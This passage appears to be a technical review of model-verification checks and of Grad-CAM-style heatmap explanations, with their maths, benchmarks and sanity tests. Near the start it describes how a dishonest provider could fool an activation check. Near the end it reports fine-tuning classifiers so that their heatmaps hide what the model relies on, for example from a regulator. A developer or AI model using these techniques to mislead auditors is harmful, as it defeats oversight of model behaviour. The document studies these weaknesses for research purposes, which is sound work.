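TOPLOC, an earlier method, sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations. Activation-DiFR reached the same accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. To detect the subtler change in Llama-3.1-8B with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.6. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of chip and the verifier on another, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes.

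These results are the strongest evidence that activations can be specific to one model, because Activation-DiFR distinguishes a model from its own quantized version. It can do so only because both sides have the same weights in the same order, so each feature should have the same activation on both. This sensitivity makes it useless for finding copies, because a copy detector such as REEF or TrFP has to treat a quantized copy as the same model.

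The check has two main limits. The verifier needs the weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. It also shows only that the activations fit the text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text in some other way and then run it through the correct model to get matching numbers. The provider would then have to pay to run the correct model, which would remove the usual motive for cheating. Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the provider chose each word by comparing the generated words with those that the verifier's copy would choose from the same random seed. It needs no activations, but takes about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization.

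## How Grad-CAM turns activation maps into explanations

Fingerprinting compares two models' activations on the same inputs, while an explanation method uses one model's activations on one input to estimate which parts of that input led to the output. The best-known explanation method for image classifiers is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed from Zhou and colleagues' class activation mapping (CAM).

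### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM works only if the network ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network reduces each sheet (the grid of responses from one filter) to its average, and one final layer multiplies these averages by weights and adds them up. Apart from a constant factor, the score for a class is

S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

where F₁ is the sum of all the values in the first sheet. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so the weighted sum can also be taken at each position first and then added up over all positions. The weighted sum at one position is the value of the heatmap there. A CAM heatmap is therefore an exact breakdown of the class score by position.

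Many networks end differently. VGGNet, for example, has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove them, add a new convolutional layer and retrain the network on 1.3 million images. The share of images it misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older classifier, the share rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down only to 44.9%.

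Grad-CAM avoids this surgery by replacing the final layer's weights with gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to one activation is the rate at which the score would change if that activation increased slightly. Any network trained in the usual way can supply it. The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the sheets A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. Choose a class and take its score y, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
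2. Calculate the gradient of y with respect to every value in every sheet.
3. Average the gradients over the Z positions of each sheet k, which gives the sheet one weight:

   αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

4. Add up the weighted sheets and set negative results to zero:

   L = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

5. Enlarge L to the size of the image by interpolating between its values, and usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

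Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, while its activation maps still keep some spatial detail. They applied ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes also covered other objects and were worse at locating the right one.

If a network ends in the layers that CAM requires, the gradient at every position in an activation map equals that map's final-layer weight times a constant. The constant is the same for all the maps, so Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same heatmap after rescaling. But Grad-CAM can also explain any output with a gradient, such as a word in a caption. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering model a photograph of a fire hydrant and asked about its color. The heatmap for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and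 the heatmap for "yellow" covered its cap.

### A worked example

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two 2×2 activation maps. The table lists the activations, the gradients of the class score, and the resulting heatmaps. HiResCAM is a later method that skips Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients over each map.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet 1, activations | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
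| Sheet 1, gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sheet 2, activations | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sheet 2, gradients | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM heatmap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM weights each activation map by the average of its gradients, which is 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second. At the bottom left, where the activations are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. At the top right, where they are 0 and 3, the sum is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0.

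The bottom-right cell of the heatmap is as bright as the top-left one, although both gradients in the bottom-right cell are zero. A small change to either activation in that cell would not change the class score. The cell is bright because the first activation map gets its weight of 0.5 from gradients in the left column, and Grad-CAM applies that weight to the whole map.

### HiResCAM and the case against averaging

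Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this side effect of averaging and proposed a simple remedy. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the sheets:

H(i, j) = Σ Aᵏ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), summed over all sheets k

In the example, the top left becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.8) = 1, the bottom left becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the bottom right becomes zero.

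Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM breaks down the class score correctly for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. The class score of such a network is a bias plus the sum of every activation times its weight, and the gradients are those weights. If the example came from such a network, the score would be the bias plus 3. The HiResCAM heatmap adds up to 3, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 1.2 before ReLU.

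The proof covers only some networks. If a network has several fully connected layers after the convolutions, as VGGNet does, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant positions. If it averages each activation map before the final layer, as ResNets and DenseNets do, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same heatmap. So for many popular classifiers, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients makes no practical difference at the last convolutional layer.

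To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object. The average distance between the Grad-CAM heatmap and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the object and the network. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, because it calculates the true contributions. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes made it look as if a network had based a lung finding on the heart or the body wall, when HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

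Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem more directly by training a network similar to VGGNet that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the CAM methods they studied still gave positive scores to regions in that part. The worked example would predict this for Grad-CAM, since a sheet's weight applies even at positions that the rest of the network ignores.

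### Other variants

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) changes how the gradients in an activation map combine into one weight. Plain averaging can give a small object too little weight, because its few strong gradients are averaged with many zeros. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and gives each position its own coefficient, calculated from the second and third derivatives of the score. The method was meant to improve heatmaps for photographs that contain several objects of the same kind.

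*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It enlarges each sheet to the size of the image, masks the image so that only the regions where the sheet is active remain visible, and runs the masked image through the network. The resulting class score determines the sheet's weight. This measures an effect on the output instead of inferring one from a slope, but it takes one run of the network for every sheet, and a layer can have hundreds or thousands.

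Like HiResCAM, LayerCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. In the worked example, both methods give the same heatmap because the only negative gradient is at a position where the activation is zero. If that activation were 1, HiResCAM would lower the top-left value to 0.2, while LayerCAM would leave it at 1. As *VR-FuseNet* (2025) describes, LayerCAM can also produce maps from earlier layers, whose sheets are larger and show finer detail.

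| Method | What multiplies the value of a sheet at one position |
|---|---|
| CAM | the final layer's weight for the sheet |
| Grad-CAM | the average gradient over the sheet |
| Grad-CAM++ | a weighted sum of the sheet's positive gradients |
| Score-CAM | a weight from the class score for the masked image |
| HiResCAM | the gradient at that position |
| LayerCAM | the gradient at that position, or zero if it is negative |

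### What Grad-CAM assumes about activations

These formulas contain no probability distribution. Grad-CAM uses the activations from one image, so it works the same way whether or not a layer's values form bell curves over many images. It also doesn't need activations to be unique to one network, since different activation maps can add up to the same heatmap.

Grad-CAM needs each channel to have a consistent meaning across images. Zhou and colleagues expect each filter to respond to some visual pattern, so that its activation map records where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives the whole map one weight, and so also assumes that the pattern counts equally for the class wherever it appears. If a filter responded to fur in one part of the image and to grass in another, a single weight could not be right for both.

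The evidence that channels have such meanings is mixed. The activation atlas of the classifier InceptionV1 shows recognisable features such as animal ears, buildings and food, but it visualises averages of whole activation vectors, not individual channels. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) found that groups of neurons in wide networks learn interpretable features, but individual neurons do not.

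This is less of a problem for Grad-CAM than it seems, because mixing the channels doesn't change the heatmap. Suppose someone replaces the two sheets in the example with their sum and their difference, and adjusts the next layer to undo the change. The new weights are 0.15 and 0.35, and

0.15 × (A¹ + A²) + 0.35 × (A¹ − A²) = 0.5 × A¹ − 0.2 × A²

which is the original heatmap before ReLU. Grad-CAM therefore withstands the reordering and rescaling of neurons that disable many activation watermarks. What needs a consistent meaning is the combination of channels that matters to the class. Score-CAM depends more on individual channels, since it turns each one into a mask, and Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM discard negative gradients channel by channel.

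All the methods also assume that each cell in the last layer corresponds to the same place in the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", though a reasonable one for convolutional networks because their layers preserve location. The match is approximate because each cell also draws on the surrounding area. Even HiResCAM's proof applies to cells in the last layer, not to pixels.

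### Finding objects without being told where they are

Zhou et al. and Selvaraju et al. both tested whether heatmaps could locate objects, using networks trained only on labels for whole images. They kept the heatmap values above 20% of the maximum for CAM and 15% for Grad-CAM, then drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right.

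The table gives error rates on ImageNet, and all rows use versions of VGGNet. "Pixel gradients" is an earlier method that uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, and c-MWP is another that traces the class score back through the network.

| Method | Wrong class, first guess | Wrong class or box, first guess | Wrong class or box, all five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% |
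| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% |
| CAM | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% |

Grad-CAM located objects slightly more accurately than CAM on the network's first guess, but less accurately over five guesses. Its first-guess lead came more from classification than from the heatmaps, because Grad-CAM explains the unaltered network, which classifies more images correctly than the altered one CAM uses. Among the images that each network classified correctly on the first guess, CAM drew the right box for about 64% and Grad-CAM for about 62%. Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it achieves nearly the same result without retraining the network.

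Using heatmaps and a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes, Zhou and colleagues also reached a five-guess error of 37.1% on the test images, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes, which is more like their own network, reached 26.7%.

Selvaraju and colleagues added a pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the object. Their version also gave credit when the heatmap stayed dim for an object that the network predicted but that wasn't in the picture. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP.

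Draelos and Carin object to using overlap with the object as evidence that an explanation is correct. A classifier may recognise trains by their tracks or boats by the water, and an accurate heatmap would then miss the object. In their experiments, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet), and crowd workers who compared 250 pairs usually found them bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Yet for these networks HiResCAM is provably the exact breakdown. Overlap depends on both the classifier and the heatmap, so a good score is weak evidence about either one alone.

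### Human trust

In the human studies, people saw Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the fine-grained picture of edges and textures that Guided Backpropagation produces. For the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a visualization for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object it depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing between the two objects would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM helped, but the workers still often chose wrongly.

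The second study tested whether explanations help people tell a better model from a worse one. Another 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16, a version of VGGNet, with pictures from the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both models had classified correctly. They rated VGG-16's relative reliability from −2 (clearly less reliable) to 2 (clearly more reliable). The average was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Workers therefore preferred the better model even without Grad-CAM, and adding the heatmap strengthened that preference. Neither study measured the effect of the plain heatmap that most people now use.

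A case study gives better evidence of practical value. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using images from a search engine, and it was right only 82% of the time on a more balanced test. Its heatmaps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors and retrained the classifier, accuracy rose to 90%, which confirmed the fault the heatmaps had suggested.

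### Vision transformers

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which have no convolutional sheets to weight. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token. It also adds a class token, which the final layer usually uses to predict the class. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), researchers apply Grad-CAM by treating the patch tokens as a spatial grid. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid. Each token feature then serves as a sheet.

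Patch tokens in a vision transformer correspond to image locations more loosely than activations in a convolutional network do. Attention mixes information from all the tokens in every block, so a token late in the network may represent much more than its own patch. Only the class token goes on to the classifier, so the gradients of the final patch tokens are zero and a heatmap computed from them is blank. Researchers have to compute the heatmap from an earlier point in the network, and the result depends on which point they choose.

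Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in each block to take the activations from and two main ways to average the gradients. Across the 12 blocks of ViT-B/16, a standard model, this gives well over 100 possible heatmaps for one image and one class. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps covered the dog, others covered the background, and some looked almost inverted.

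They then read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Readers of most of these papers can't tell which of the possible heatmaps the figures show, and authors could pick the most convincing one without saying so. The papers came from three open-access sources, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

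In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) fixed these choices in advance and compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks and 1,000 images. For Grad-CAM, the table gives the share of images where the heatmap's brightest point fell inside a box around the object, and the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell within the object's exact outline.

| Network | How it combines information | Brightest point in the box | Brightness within the outline |
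|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention across the whole image | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a condensed version of the image | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within windows and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention, a cheaper form | 0.70 | 0.39 |
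| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random heatmap | | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's scores on the first measure are nearly perfect for several transformers, but the boxes are so large that a random point lands in one 61% of the time. The second measure is stricter, and at best 60% of the brightness lies on the object. VarGrad, which is based on how pixel gradients vary when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM did poorly by both measures on the two networks with linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues found that the last-layer activations of these two networks vary less across the image than Swin's, which leaves less spatial information for a heatmap.

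Grad-CAM++ was even less dependable. Its brightest point fell inside the box for 97% of images on ResNet-50 but only 49% on ViT-B/16, which is below chance. Its heatmaps on ViT-B/16 also changed drastically when the image changed slightly, with an average instability score of 17.18, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM. This is probably because the formula for its coefficients divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every token influences every other. A few images account for most of the average. In a second run on 100 images, the median was 2.0, but one image scored 523.

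### Do the highlighted regions drive the prediction?

A heatmap is faithful if the regions it highlights are those that affect the model's output. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by covering one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the class score changed. The correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM heatmap was 0.254, averaged over 2,510 images, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the earlier methods they tested, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak.

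Later studies mostly use two related tests, which the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes. In the deletion test, the researcher removes pixels, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and plots the model's confidence in the class. If the heatmap marks the important pixels, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. In the insertion test, the researcher adds the pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and the area should be large. The survey found no consistent ranking of CAM methods across networks, although Score-CAM did better than most.

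Score-CAM shows that a method can locate objects well and still do poorly on these tests. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), its heatmaps overlapped the animals better than those of any other method on two photo sets, one of birds and one of pets. But its deletion score on the birds, where lower is better, was 0.426, about 2.6 times that of the paper's own method.

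HiResCAM has done well in recent comparisons. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tested a new method against HiResCAM and several others on brain scans and PASCAL VOC photographs. On the photographs, the new method beat every rival on insertion except HiResCAM, from which it did not differ significantly (p = 0.46). On the brain scans, it scored slightly higher than HiResCAM, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. LayerCAM was the best of the older methods at the pointing game, but its heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the classifier.

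Grad-CAM can score only slightly better than a random ordering of pixels. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for plant diseases, compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of leaves. The insertion score was 0.932 for Grad-CAM, 0.925 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.902 for adding pixels in random order. A diseased leaf fills most of such a picture, so almost any large group of pixels is enough for the classifier. The two methods differed more when only the highlighted region was left in the image. The classifier's confidence then fell by 41.5% on average for Grad-CAM and by 61.6% for Grad-CAM++.

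Researchers have also built CAM methods for transformers. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) scored such methods by removing the 196 patches of each image one by one, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and taking the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, AGCAM scored 0.37 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38. Attention rollout, an earlier transformer method that multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks, scored 0.27.

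Faithfulness correlation, a different kind of test, gave no useful result. It alters random groups of pixels and checks whether the groups with higher heatmap values change the output more. Nishankar and colleagues got average scores between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every network, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). These results reflect the test more than the heatmaps, since each group had only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. *NObSP* (2026) also found scores near zero for all the CAM methods it compared, and argues that a test of single pixels doesn't suit heatmaps that are coarse by design. It removes whole patches instead.

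How a researcher removes pixels also matters. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four classifiers of defects on semiconductor wafers, replacing deleted pixels with zeros. Attention rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, where lower is better, while Grad-CAM on the other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Because both the networks and the explanation methods differed, Jia and colleagues also applied RISE, which covers random parts of the image and needs no access to the network's interior. With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1, better than with attention rollout or Grad-CAM, and the similar scores suggest that the gap came from the explanation methods. Resolution may explain part of it, since the last layer of Swin-Tiny, one of the Grad-CAM networks, had only two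 by two cells for these small images, while the vision transformer had 256 patches.

When Jia and colleagues filled the deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros, the ranking of the networks reversed. Both fillers produce images unlike the classifier's training images, and neither is obviously right. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the network, explanation method and filler with any faithfulness score, since changing any of them can change which heatmap looks best.

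## Whether explanation heatmaps depend on the model

Randomization tests replace what the model has learned and keep the image the same, unlike deletion and insertion tests, which alter the image but not the model. If the heatmap does not change, it reflects only the image or the network's architecture.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. They usually started at the output layer and worked down, randomizing one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

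In the label test, a second network was trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. It memorized the wrong labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't explain how images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared heatmaps with four measures:

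- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, from the lowest value to the highest.
- A second version of this correlation uses absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
- The last measure is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture.

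| Method | How it computes the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel | passed |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's sheets | passed |
| Gradient × input | gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | changed in sign, but looked similar |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, times the difference between the two | changed in sign, but looked similar |
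| Guided Backpropagation | gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | failed |

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because they gave almost the same heatmaps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM in their studies of trust, so the participants may have been judging heatmaps that depended little on the networks' weights.

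The mixed results depend on whether the correlation compares signed or absolute values. If randomization changes three pixels from 3, −2 and 1 to −3, 2 and −1, their absolute values stay in the same order, so the absolute correlation is 1, but the signed correlation is −1. For Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the absolute correlation stayed high. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped close to zero once the last layer was random.

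Multiplying by the input explains much of the resemblance. The background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so the product there is zero for any model, and the outline of the digit always shows. Guided Backpropagation behaves more like an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. To show how edges can appear without training, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding neurons are active. The same neurons are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at an edge, even if the weights are random.

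### Why randomizing from the top changes so little

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to using the weight test to rank methods. Several of them had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network in shares and does badly on the test. But when they covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important regions much better than the gradient methods that do best on the weight test.

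Their explanation is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to some part of an image, no upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap will mark that part as unimportant both before and after the randomization. In an experiment with VGG-16, they kept everything up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. The surface of a lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant in the LRP heatmaps, and the outline of a fish stayed important.

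Large activations also tend to dominate regardless of the weights above them. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every value in the strong group is at least ten times any value in the weak group. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is about 3%. This rises to 25% if there are 100 times as many weak values as strong ones, so the effect depends on how rare the strong activations are.

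Randomizing one layer barely changes the output of some networks. In a ResNet, skip connections carry each block's input around the block and add it to the block's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. A faithful heatmap should also stay similar in that case.

These arguments apply to Grad-CAM, though the comparison did not include it. Until the randomization reaches the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM uses the same activation maps and only their weights change, so any position where all the maps are zero stays dark. Grad-CAM's heatmaps should therefore change only partly during the first steps.

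### Noisy and smooth heatmaps

Binder and colleagues also showed that noise improves a method's score. For two matching patches A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If both heatmaps are random noise, the covariance is about zero. For values between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009, so with a variance of 0.04 in each patch the second factor is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. The test would read this as a nearly perfect response to randomization, although the noise explains nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps them pass.

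Smooth heatmaps have the opposite problem, because SSIM can rate them as similar even when they are unrelated. If the variance in each patch is only 0.0001 and there is no covariance, the second factor of SSIM is 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82. Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid, so its heatmaps are very smooth. This probably explains why its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed, although Grad-CAM passed overall.

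Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but conclude that it can only show whether randomization has an effect. It can't rank two methods that both respond to randomization.

### The choice of images and task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original sanity checks used tasks in which a good heatmap may look the same for trained and untrained networks. A digit image contains only the digit, and many ImageNet photographs have one centered object. An untrained network may respond mainly to that object, and a trained network should too. We could then learn nothing about the method from similar heatmaps.

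They built tasks that separate the two cases. In one, each image combined two small photographs, one from a group of five classes (such as espresso or banana) and one from another five (such as baboon or payphone). The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on this task to about 77% accuracy, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph. With an untrained network, or one trained on ImageNet but not on the new task, both methods highlighted both photographs. Tasks based on digits with extra shapes or missing halves gave similar results.

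The evidence consists of example heatmaps for two methods, neither of them Grad-CAM. These examples show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a model has learned. They don't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs, where a user who gets the same heatmap from a trained and an untrained network learns nothing about the training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods pass the test on a suitable task, passing is too weak a requirement to choose between them.

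### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. They first tested whether the order of randomization matters, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step whether they started from the top or the bottom. But heatmaps changed faster when they started from the bottom, including those from methods that had seemed almost unaffected, such as Guided Backpropagation.

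One of the two new tests reduces noise by averaging each method's heatmaps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This raised the similarity scores of the gradient methods but only slightly narrowed the largest gap between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The other test makes no direct comparison between heatmaps. It measures the entropy ξ of a heatmap, which is high when the pixel values are spread evenly over many levels, before and after randomizing the whole network:

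q = (ξ_after − ξ_before) / ξ_before

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful heatmap to become more disordered when the model is randomized, so a higher q is better. On this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the original order.

The heatmaps from all ten tested methods, including Grad-CAM, changed to some degree under randomization, but all ten methods scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a heatmap of random numbers ranked slightly above Grad-CAM. On the entropy test, Grad-CAM's low score may be partly an artifact of its final ReLU. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere in a randomized network, the heatmap is blank and its entropy is zero, so Grad-CAM gets the worst possible score even though its heatmap changed completely.

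The new tests are only modestly more reliable. Hedström and colleagues scored each test on whether it stays steady under small disturbances and reacts to large ones, with 1 as the ideal score. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new ones between 0.53 and 0.74.

The critics of the randomization test mostly defend methods that failed it, and none of them shows that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are independent of the model. Grad-CAM therefore still passes, but this shows only that its heatmaps depend on the model, not how much. The result doesn't extend to all related methods, since LayerCAM's heatmaps hardly changed under randomization in *SVD-Fusion CAM*.

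### Randomization tests in 2026

Researchers still use the weight test on new methods, with very different outcomes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that looks for a set of pixels sufficient for the model. On 100 ImageNet images, the paper compares the method's masks for a trained network with those for a fully randomized one. The correlation was 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped in only 4% of their combined area. Randomizing every layer also avoids the objection about preserved lower layers.

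*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, a relative of LRP, by randomizing only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. The heatmaps hardly changed, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00. Binder and colleagues' argument implies some similarity, because all the convolutional layers kept their weights. But randomizing three layers made no visible difference to the SplitLRP heatmaps, while the plain gradient scored no higher than 0.42 in the same test.

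*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out in its checklist for reporting explanations that a method can pass the weight test and still be of no practical use. The test also compares a working model with a broken one. For anyone who relies on heatmaps, a more demanding question is how much the heatmaps can change while the model keeps working.

### Changing the heatmaps of a working model

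Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to give misleading heatmaps. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · heatmap penalty

One version of the penalty pushed the heatmap toward the frame of the image, wherever the object was. Another lowered the heatmap values of the pixels that had originally been most important. A third moved the heatmap's center of mass and was counted as successful if the shift was at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.

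The table shows the results of the attacks on Grad-CAM. The first number in each cell is the share of 10,000 test images on which the attack succeeded, and the second is the model's top-1 accuracy.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 72.4% | –, 76.1% | –, 74.4% |
| Highlight the frame | 89.2%, 71.5% | 97.3%, 74.2% | 81.8%, 73.7% |
| Hide the most important pixels | 96.0%, 72.1% | 99.9%, 74.7% | 98.3%, 73.1% |
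| Shift the center | 81.0%, 70.6% | 67.3%, 74.7% | 72.7%, 72.4% |

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2 points, and the attacks worked on images that the models had not seen during fine-tuning. Heo and colleagues found it harder to swap the heatmaps for two classes, which they tried on pictures that combined an elephant and a fire truck. The swap succeeded on ResNet50 for 76% of images for one class and 87.5% for the other, but almost never on DenseNet121.

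Heo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models had begun to use other parts of the image. They disturbed parts of the images in order of importance and measured the effect on the prediction. When the order came from the original heatmaps, the original and fine-tuned versions of DenseNet121 reacted almost identically. When it came from the new heatmaps, the effect was smaller than with a random order. The fine-tuned model still relied on roughly the same regions, but its heatmaps no longer showed them.

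Heo and colleagues' result is the most serious for Grad-CAM because it shows that a method can pass the randomization tests and still be easy to manipulate. They imagine a developer who hides a model's reliance on race or sex from a regulator. Their manipulation of a ResNet50 survived small random changes to the weights. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was harder to manipulate, and a convincing attack reduced the model's top-five accuracy by about 10%.

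### Changing the image

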